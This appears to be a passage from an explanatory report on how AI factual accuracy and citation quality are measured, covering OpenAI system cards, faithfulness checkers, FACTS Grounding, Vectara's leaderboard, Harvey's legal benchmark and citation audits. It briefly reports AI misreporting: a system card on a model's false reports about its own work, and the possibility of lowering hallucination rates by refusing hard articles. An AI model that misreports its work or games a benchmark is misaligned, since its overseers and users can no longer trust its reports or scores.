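A 60 per cent reduction could take an error rate from 20 to 8 per cent or from 2 to 0.8 per cent. A doctor deciding whether to check every answer needs to know how many errors remain, which can't be worked out from the percentage reduction alone.

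The reductions can be combined only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader and settings both times, and GPT-5's two claim-level rates show how much a figure can change from one card to the next. If the conditions did match, a 52.5 per cent reduction in errors on high-stakes prompts from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, followed by a 60 per cent reduction from GPT-5.5 Instant to the updated Sol, would mean that Sol made 81 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant.

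The July and August results for Sol seem inconsistent because they compare different models. In July, OpenAI compared the original Sol with GPT-5.5. In August, it compared an updated Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant. By then, the response-level rate had also changed to include responses with any factual error. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, it included only those with a major one, so a newer model could have a higher published rate without being less accurate.

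The main test of factual accuracy in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses conversations that users flagged. OpenAI expects error rates in these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading the rates as estimates of how often ChatGPT is wrong. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was largest when the models had little time to reason. The card also covers a separate problem, the model's false reports about its own work.

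### What outsiders cannot check

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests that use them. They cannot check whether the prompts are representative, or whether the grader missed errors or classed serious mistakes as minor. They also cannot rerun an old model under the new procedure, which would be the simplest way to find out why GPT-5's claim-level rate changed.

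The reliability of a comparison also depends on the number of conversations tested. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on separate samples of 1,000 responses each, the difference between response-level rates of 7.3 and 5.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 responses each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Aigazine mentions "thousands of prompts", which is too vague to tell whether chance could explain the difference.

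The tests on LongFact and FActScore are easier to repeat because the prompts are public and OpenAI published its instructions to the grader. Researchers could give the same prompts to models from Google, Anthropic and other developers and grade all the responses the same way.

Error rates would be much harder to compare if each company measured them on its own users' conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for programming could have a lower rate than one they use mainly for medical questions, even if it is less accurate on both subjects. A fair comparison would give every model the same conversations, the same access to the web and the same grader.

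## Checking an answer against a supplied document

To check a ChatGPT answer against the web, a grader first has to find the right evidence. If a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the grader already has the evidence and only has to decide whether it supports each claim. This test detects misrepresentations of the document but not factual errors.

### Ways to compare a claim with a document

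Suppose a document contains the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to pedestrians on 27 May 1937 and to cars the next day." A chatbot summarises it as "The bridge opened to cars on 27 May 1937." The date is wrong, but every word of the summary is in the document, so a program that counts shared words would give it a perfect score. Such programs are common and need little computing power, but Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *Faithfulness metric fusion* that many studies found these programs agree with human graders less closely than other methods do.

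Textual entailment models, like the classifier in Maynez and colleagues' study, also take account of how words fit together. Developers train them on pairs of sentences that people have labelled "implies", "neither" or "contradicts". For the bridge sentence and its summary, a classifier might return probabilities of 5 per cent for "implies", 10 per cent for "neither" and 85 per cent for "contradicts", so the claim would count as contradicted.

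Many of these classifiers were trained on short texts, so a common way to check a claim against a long document is to compare it with each sentence separately and keep the highest score for "implies". This fails when the support is split between sentences. If the document read "The bridge opened to pedestrians on 27 May 1937. Cars followed the next day", neither sentence alone would support the correct claim that it opened to cars on 28 May.

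Another method turns the summary into questions, such as "When did the bridge open to cars?" A question-answering model answers once from the summary and once from the document. Here the answers, "27 May 1937" and "the next day", differ, so the program flags the claim. The question shows the user which detail is in doubt. But the method can miss the error if it asks the wrong question, such as "What opened on 27 May 1937?", which has the same answer in both texts. A crude comparison can also flag correct claims, because "28 May 1937" would be correct but wouldn't match "the next day".

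Small trained checkers take a document and a claim and return one score for how well the document supports the claim. Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett released a family of them, MiniCheck, in 2024. For part of the training data, they had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact could be inferred only by combining two sentences, then removed one of those sentences so that the document no longer supported the fact. These examples train the checker to combine sentences, which it must do to work out when the bridge opened to cars. MiniCheck should give the faulty summary a low score, but the score would not show whether the document contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

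HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a similar checker from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. It gives a summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A score of 0.1 for the bridge summary would mark it as wrong but wouldn't show that the date was the problem.

The most flexible grader is a large language model. Its prompt contains the document, the summary and instructions for judging, and it can return a reason with its verdict, for example that cars had to wait until 28 May. It can handle long documents and simple date arithmetic without special training, but each check costs more. Malin and colleagues report that several studies found language models too often accept a text as faithful, and that asking for a rating on a scale works better than a yes or no. In their own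 tests, they combined several of these measures, using human ratings to set the weight of each. The combination agreed with people better than any single measure did, although they had only about 100 rated examples for each type of task.

### FACTS Grounding and its panel of judges

FACTS Grounding, part of Google's FACTS suite, tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,719 requests, half of them public. Human writers paired each request with a text from the web. The texts average about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 32,000. About half the texts cover medicine and law, and the rest cover technology, finance and retail.

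Each model is instructed to use only the document. Most requests involve finding facts, or finding and summarising them. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that needed mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so a high score doesn't mean a model can reliably calculate a company's profit margin from its accounts.

Three language models judge every answer, because a model tends to favour its own writing. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

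A model could do well under this rule with answers that contain almost no information. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The answer is faithful to the document but doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three agree that it does not. Because this decision must be unanimous, some vague answers probably still pass.

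Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge on about 400 human-labelled answers. With one prompt, GPT-4o matched the human labels on 84 per cent of the answers, because most were faithful, but it accepted 98 per cent of the unfaithful ones. The researchers chose the prompts that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, accepting unfaithful answers and rejecting faithful ones.

| Judge, with its chosen prompt | Unfaithful answers accepted | Faithful answers rejected |
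|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

If 70 per cent of a model's answers were faithful, judges with these error rates would score it at about 83 per cent (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 76 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 68 per cent (GPT-4o). Changing the judges can therefore change the scores even if the answers stay the same.

Google did change them for the second version, which uses the same requests. Cheng and colleagues published its scores in December 2025.

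| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

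*Scores on FACTS Grounding v2. The margins of error are between 2 and 3.3 points.*

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 13 points higher on the suite's test of facts recalled from memory. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the requests. This rate counts whole responses, and it includes faithful answers that did not properly address the request.

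Scores on the first version were higher. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a best result of 87.8 per cent, which Google reported for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is almost 14 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the second version. The new judges are the most likely reason, although the preview may also have differed from the model Cheng and colleagues tested.

Google's models take three of the top four places on a benchmark that Google built. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the website Kaggle keeps the private requests and runs the tests, but Google also owns Kaggle. Other researchers can at least repeat the test on the public half.

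### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard covers only summaries. Each model receives an article with instructions to use only that article, infer nothing and write no more than a fifth of the article's length. HHEM then scores the summary. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so it is a response-level rate.

A model may also reply that it cannot summarise the article. Such replies don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95 per cent.

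In late 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are fairly simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. The articles are private, to stop developers from training their models on them. Vectara tested the models again and published these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
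|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Models from Mistral, DeepSeek (V3.2) and IBM (Granite 4) came close to Flash-Lite's rate. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, while some of the most capable models of their time had rates above 10 per cent. Vectara points out that many of the models above 10 per cent are "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They may draw more inferences from an article, which the prompt forbids, but the rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

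The ranking looks quite different from FACTS Grounding's, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four. This may be partly because a short, vague summary is safe on Vectara's leaderboard but can fail on FACTS Grounding for not addressing the request. FACTS Grounding is more useful for choosing a model to answer questions about contracts, and Vectara's leaderboard for choosing one to write thousands of plain summaries.

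Vectara also hosts FaithJudge, a leaderboard on which a language model judges the answers. The judge's prompt includes examples of errors that people have marked in other models' answers about the same article. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates are not directly comparable with the HHEM rates, because both the judge and the test differ.

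Vectara sells access to HHEM and to a Hallucination Corrector, and the article introducing the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. The company benefits if customers believe that even leading models need a detector. The rates may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check them. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's guide to the project, the leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, may give different scores.

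### Why the old and new rates don't form a trend

Rates are much higher on the new leaderboard than on the old one because Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the classifier, not because models got worse. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, which Vectara introduced in *HHEM 2.1*.

Harder articles alone could explain a large rise, just as dropping easy questions can lower a model's score on AA-Omniscience. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, since the one-fifth limit is 100 words for a 500-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word article. A longer summary, like a longer ChatGPT response, is more likely to contain at least one error, even if the model is no less accurate per sentence.

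A graph that joined the two sets of rates would therefore mostly show the effect of the new test. Rates for different models on the new leaderboard are comparable, because every model gets the same articles and prompt, and the same version of HHEM scores them all.

### When one invented detail fails the whole task

Most leaderboards report unsupported claims as a separate rate, but in the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a test of legal work, they determine whether the work receives any credit. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, built LAB around simulated client matters. The model receives a fixed set of documents and is asked for a piece of work that a lawyer could review.

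LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, based on the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model has to read eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that take effect when the company's ownership changes, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria in the scoring guide, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

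Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from the same project and adds a check of every piece of work against the source documents. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. Minor errors do not affect the score. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added the check because lawyers in Harvey's studies cared a great deal about hallucinations when choosing between outputs.

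Three models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, judge whether the work meets the criteria. The score, taken after the hallucination check, is the average share of judges who find that it meets every criterion.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
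| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

*Selected results from December 2026.*

Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than any other entry in the top 15, but ranked tenth. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If these were spread randomly across tasks, about 19 per cent of tasks would have none, so its score could not have been much higher than that even if it had met every criterion.

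The check made little difference to Astra for Law 6.2, which averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task and so can have lost credit for them on at most 3 or 4 per cent of the tasks. Most of its failures must come from missed criteria. A model with a 96 per cent chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet them all only about 10 per cent of the time if the misses were independent.

The previous version of the test had no hallucination check. When that version launched, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 14.2 per cent, for Claude Fable 5. The tasks and judges have also changed since then, so comparing that score with the new ones would not show the effect of the check alone.

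### Hard cases

Suppose the summary of the bridge document adds that the bridge is in California, which is true but not in the document. Vectara and FACTS Grounding both tell models not to use outside knowledge, so a strict grader would mark the claim as unsupported. FACTS Grounding makes an exception for claims that need no support, and its judges have to decide whether the location is one of them. If they decide it needs support, the summary fails just as it would for a false date. Some of the summaries counted in a published rate of 10 per cent may therefore contain nothing false.

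Reasonable inferences cause similar disagreements. In Vectara's article on panic attacks, the writer describes having one at 19 in a dorm room. Most readers would conclude that the writer was a student, but Vectara tells models in its prompt not to infer. The claim would probably pass Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test.

Sometimes the support for a claim is spread over distant passages. In Vectara's chip manual, the settings of certain pins determine the order in which the chip tries different ways of starting up, but the order itself is in a separate table. A grader that sees only one of these passages will mark a correct claim as unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues point out that specialised classifiers often cannot read long texts or do the reasoning needed to connect their parts.

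This makes it harder to interpret Vectara's finding that hallucination rates rise with article length. Models may make more mistakes with long articles, but their summaries may also be longer, and HHEM may miss more of the supporting text. People could separate these causes by reading a sample of the summaries HHEM flagged and counting errors per sentence.

A faithful summary of a false document, such as the magazine article with the wrong opening year for the bridge, passes all of these tests. Malin and colleagues told their human graders to treat the reference text as true even if it was out of date.

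Researchers also deliberately test models with false documents. In NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered texts, a model that answers from memory will give the original fact instead of the one in the text. With the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' method, which favours words from the supplied text, Mistral 7B answered correctly 36 per cent of the time on NQ-Swap and 57 per cent on another set, in which the texts agreed with what the model had learned. An earlier method, AdaCAD, did better on NQ-Swap (74 per cent) than on the other set (48 per cent).

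## Checking whether citations support the text

A chatbot that searches the web, unlike one summarising a supplied document, chooses its own sources and attaches citations to its sentences, usually as links. Even if a sentence is true, its citation may not support it, because the cited page may not exist or may be about something else.

### Five questions about a citation

| Question | What a program can do | What can cause a wrong verdict |
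|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search catalogues, web archives and publishers' records | The records are incomplete |
| Does the link open? | Request the page and read the status code | The site blocks programs, or the publisher has moved the page |
| Is it the source the answer names? | Compare title, author, publisher and date | Another site has republished the article |
| Does it support the statement? | Give the page and the statement to a grader | A paywall hides the text, or the page has changed |
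| Is it a suitable source for the statement? | Look up the publisher in a list of ratings | A publisher can be suitable for one claim and not for another |

Programs can test millions of links. Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, tested 16 million web addresses that six AI assistants had cited. beSpacific's *New Study*, which reposted the results, says that 2.38 per cent of the addresses ChatGPT cited returned a "not found" error, compared with 0.84 per cent for Google Search. Google lists pages it has visited, so its dead links are mostly pages that publishers later moved or deleted. If ChatGPT's links go dead at the same rate, about a third of its dead links once worked.

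A citation can link to a source that contains the information but is not the one it names. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers checked every citation and sorted it into one of four groups, one of which was for this error. A program that checks only for support would pass such a citation, but a reader who copied it would credit the wrong source.

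Paywalls are a problem for any program that has to read the cited page. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search tools, could not retrieve about 15 per cent of the cited pages because they were paywalled or unavailable. If a grader counts unreadable pages as no support, it will mark some well-sourced sentences as unsupported. If it excludes those citations, a chatbot that invents many links may look better than it should.

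Cited pages can also change after the chatbot answers. Suppose a chatbot correctly copies the toll from the Golden Gate Bridge's website, and the toll goes up a week later. A grader who opens the link after that will find that the page contradicts the answer. Saving a copy of each page when the chatbot answers avoids this, but outside researchers often can't see exactly what the chatbot read.

Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim it is cited for. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35 per cent of their answers to foreign policy questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government wants people to believe, but a poor one for Russian losses in a war. Counting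 citations by publisher doesn't distinguish between these uses. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own model, so the figure depends on that model's judgement.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

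Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. They required a citation for every sentence about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. Human annotators then applied Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to each sentence, using all its cited pages together.

To measure precision, the annotators judged each citation separately. A citation counted if it supported the whole sentence. A citation that supported only part of the sentence also counted if all the citations together supported the whole and none of them did so alone. Without this exception, a chatbot would have lost points for combining sources.

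The following answer has four statements and five citations, to pages A to E.

| Statement | Cited pages | Content of the pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and has two towers. | A, B, C | A gives the year. B and C each mention the two towers. | Yes | 3 |
| Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer. | D | D names Strauss. | Yes | 1 |
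| It had the longest main span of any suspension bridge until 1981. | E | The bridge held the record until 1964. | No | 0 |
| It crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay. | None | – | No | – |

Two of the four statements are fully supported, so citation recall is 50 per cent. Four of the five citations count, so citation precision is 80 per cent.

Neither recall nor precision shows which statements are true. The false statement about the span and the true one about the bay lower recall equally. Deleting the citation to page E would raise precision to 100 per cent but leave the false date in place. Citing hundreds of pages after every sentence would raise recall but lower precision.

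*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaces the annotators with a textual entailment model. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains, ALCE also tests recall on all the cited sources together, but tests precision by removing one source at a time. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. In the bridge answer, B and C both mention the towers, so the sentence is still supported when either one is removed. ALCE therefore counts neither towards precision, which comes to 40 per cent, half of Liu and colleagues' figure for the same answer.

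The choice of formula makes a similar difference to the scores of real answers. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers with ALCE's measures and with its own, which penalise surplus citations less. Precision was 39.5 per cent by ALCE's formula and 72.3 per cent by the paper's own. Recall hardly differed, at 23.7 and 26.1 per cent.

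ALCE's automatic verdicts matched human labels 85 per cent of the time for citation recall and 78 per cent for citation precision. Human annotators disagreed with about a third of its verdicts that a citation was irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the entailment model, which can't detect partial support.

### The first results, from 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers and rated how useful each one seemed. When three annotators judged the same answer, any two of them agreed at least 82 per cent of the time.

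| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The average recall was 51.5 per cent and the average precision 74.5 per cent. YouChat cited very little, which lowered the average recall. Without it, the average would be 65 per cent.

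The engines with the most precise citations seemed the least useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it was calculated from the averages of only four products, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues found that Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which is a plausible reason for the correlation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution that the cited pages supported but that didn't answer the question.

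Recall also depended on the questions. It averaged 63 per cent for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia, but 44 per cent for the All Souls essay questions, which few web pages answer directly.

### The Tow Center's test with news excerpts

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a February 2025 test of a simpler skill, finding the article that a passage comes from. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and gave it to eight AI search tools. They asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher and date, and to link to it. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

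The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 per cent, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often. SimpleQA shows the same trade-off between guessing and abstaining.

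In 200 responses, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the article correctly. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page instead of the article, an error that a test for dead links would miss. Perplexity Pro linked to republished copies of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. A republished copy may support the answer as well as the original does, but it deprives the newspaper of credit and readers.

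The 60 per cent figure comes from a test in which the tools only had to identify articles, so it is not the share of false statements in AI answers about the news. The researchers ran each query once, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that a second run would probably give different responses. All eight tools have changed a great deal since early 2025.

### What DeepTRACE's 97.5 per cent counts

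DeepTRACE covers both ordinary AI search and deep research, in which a system runs many searches and writes a long report. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine such systems 303 questions. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated topics, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and experts in various fields contributed the rest.

A language model split each answer into sentences and marked which ones were relevant to the question. It then compared sentences with the pages that the answer listed, about 80,000 comparisons in all. Two of the resulting measures resemble citation recall and precision:

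- The unsupported share is the percentage of relevant sentences that none of the listed pages supports.
- Citation accuracy is the percentage of citations whose page supports the sentence.

The unsupported share is more lenient than citation recall because any page in the list can support a sentence, even if the answer doesn't cite that page for it. If page A in the bridge example mentioned San Francisco Bay, DeepTRACE would count the uncited statement about the bay as supported.

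| System | Sentences per answer | Relevant sentences | Relevant sentences without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
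| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3%* |

*\* The text of the study gives 40.3 per cent.*

Perplexity's 97.5 per cent is the share of relevant sentences in its answers that none of the listed pages supported. The answers averaged 30 sentences, of which the grader considered about seven relevant, so these unsupported sentences made up about 22 per cent of the whole answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not check the answers for truth, so the figure doesn't show how many sentences were false.

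Even with the right definition, the figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Perplexity's answers contained about 0.2 citations per sentence, or six per answer. If 58 per cent were accurate, three or four sentences per answer had a supporting citation. But 2.5 per cent of seven relevant sentences is less than one sentence in every five answers. Most of the accurate citations would have to be on sentences that the grader considered irrelevant, although it had been told that sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Averaging across answers can produce some mismatch, but probably not this much.

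The GPT-5 figures also look odd because, for both modes, the relevant share and the unsupported share add up to exactly 100 per cent, although the first is a share of all sentences and the second a share of the relevant ones. This may be a coincidence or a mistake in the table. The grader may also be unreliable, since its ratings of support correlated at only 0.62 with human judgements in a sample of 100.

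A long list of links is weak evidence that an answer is well sourced. YouChat's deep research listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left two thirds of them uncited in the text.

### Right answers with bad links

A chatbot can answer correctly and still give a useless source. Just Facts, an American research institute, asked paid versions of four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions about US public policy and told them to list the web addresses they had used. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026), by the institute's president, James Agresti, reports that 46 per cent of the 419 sources the chatbots gave existed and were valid.

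| Verdict on the source | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid | 192 |
| The page does not exist | 104 |
| The page does not answer the question | 77 |
| The page is about something else | 18 |
| The page contradicts the chatbot's answer | 15 |
| The page is false, according to Just Facts | 13 |

Agresti searched the Internet Archive and Google for the 104 missing pages and found no trace of 86 of them. The other 18 may have existed once.

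The chatbots did much better on the questions themselves, answering 326 of 400 correctly. Just Facts published separate accuracy percentages for questions aimed at left-wing and right-wing falsehoods. Those percentages fit a split of 67 and 33 questions, which can be used to calculate each chatbot's overall accuracy.

| Chatbot | Correct answers* | Valid sources |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 81% | 57% |
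| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | 44% |

*\* Calculated from the published percentages and the total number of wrong answers.*

The accuracy of the four chatbots' answers was almost no help in predicting how good their citations were. All four were about equally accurate, but ChatGPT's sources were valid nearly twice as often as Grok's. Claude gave the most correct answers but had the second-worst sources.

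At least 134 of the 326 right answers, or 41 per cent, had no valid source. This minimum comes from the totals and assumes that each valid source belonged to a different right answer.

Part of the gap comes from the format. Some questions offered only two options, so a guess would be right half the time, but a chatbot is unlikely to guess the address of a page that contains the evidence. The chatbots also received the questions in a spreadsheet, which is not how most people use them. At first, Gemini couldn't read the file and answered questions it had made up.

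Just Facts wrote the questions, decided which answers were right and judged the sources. Its verdicts that 13 pages were false are the most open to political dispute, but counting all 13 as valid would raise the share of valid sources only from 46 to 49 per cent. Others can check much more easily whether a page exists, and Just Facts has published its data.

A quarter of these sources did not exist, about ten times the rate of dead links that Ahrefs found for ChatGPT. A likely reason is that the links in Ahrefs' sample came mostly from web searches, which return addresses of pages that the search tool has found. A model that writes an address from memory can produce one that looks right but does not exist.

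### Invented academic references

References to journal articles are especially easy to invent, because they follow a fixed pattern of authors, title, journal and year. A program can search for the title in a catalogue such as PubMed, but it should also compare the other details, because a reference may list the wrong authors for a real title or give an identification number that belongs to a different article.

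Counts of faulty references often mix invented references with real ones that contain smaller mistakes. Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) describes an audit of health advice from chatbots in which references scored an average of 40 per cent for completeness and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A real reference with no page numbers also counts as incomplete, so the completeness score does not show how many references were invented. The researchers wrote questions that pushed the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, so ordinary questions might produce better lists.

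Estimates of how often language models invent references vary widely. Issues & Insights quotes a 2026 study in *The Lancet* as saying that earlier research put the share of fabricated references at 30 to 69 per cent on biomedical subjects. The rate depends on the model, the topic and whether the model can search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, used one prompt on ten topics without document retrieval. It notes that repeating the same prompt may produce different references, so nobody can replicate its list exactly.

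Some invented references survive peer review. The *Lancet* study found 4,046 of them in 2,810 published biomedical papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of those papers by the time of the audit. The number of invented references rose steeply as researchers adopted language models. The timing suggests that models wrote many of them, but it can't show which ones.

An answer may cite a real source that doesn't support it. SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical answers, compares each statement with the sources cited for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup showed answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering. "Fully supported" is a strict standard for a long answer, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail it.

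In medicine, a source may fully support a sentence and still be the wrong one for the reader's question, as when a parent asks about a child's dose and the answer cites a trial in adults. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what readers need to know about a study, including its design, its date and the people it covered.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the answer did not come from the cited source. A model may generate the Golden Gate Bridge's opening date, 1937, from its training and then search for a page that agrees. The citation would be accurate and useful to a reader who wants to check the date. But the reader might wrongly assume that the model took the date from the page and would have given a different date if the page had.

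The practice is riskier when the model's memory is wrong. A model that recalls the date as 1936 and searches for a matching page may find the faulty magazine article. Citing it would make the false date look well sourced, even though most pages about the bridge give the right one.

Some methods add citations after the text is written. RARR (2022) takes a finished text, searches for evidence, and revises the text to reflect and cite what it finds. The method in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* adds and removes citations without changing the answer. For LLaMA 2 13B, this raised citation recall on ALCE from 15 to 27 per cent and citation precision from 33 to 61 per cent. Because the scores can rise this much without any change to the wording, a high score is no evidence that the model based its answer on the pages it cites.

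Researchers can test whether a model relies on a source by changing the source's content. ClashEval, a 2024 study, gave models documents with false information on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that the models adopted the false information more than 60 per cent of the time. The document clearly shaped those answers. The models may have relied on memory for the rest, as Mistral 7B often did when researchers swapped the facts in the texts it was given.

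These experiments give the model the document before it answers, so they don't measure how often a chatbot answers first and then searches for a citation. A closer test would give a chatbot search results that all date the bridge's opening to 1936. If it answered "1937" and cited one of those pages, the date must have come from somewhere else, while an answer of "1936" would mean it had probably used the page.

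The chatbots in the Just Facts study cannot have taken their answers from the 86 cited pages that seem never to have existed. Agresti suspects they relied on Wikipedia, Reddit or his own institute's website without citing them. They may instead have answered from memory, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Records of what a system searched for and opened, such as those behind Singha Roy and colleagues' counts of opened documents, would help to separate pages the model used as sources from pages it found after writing. If a page first appears in the record after the model has drafted a sentence, it cannot have been the source of that sentence.

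## Tests in which the source is missing

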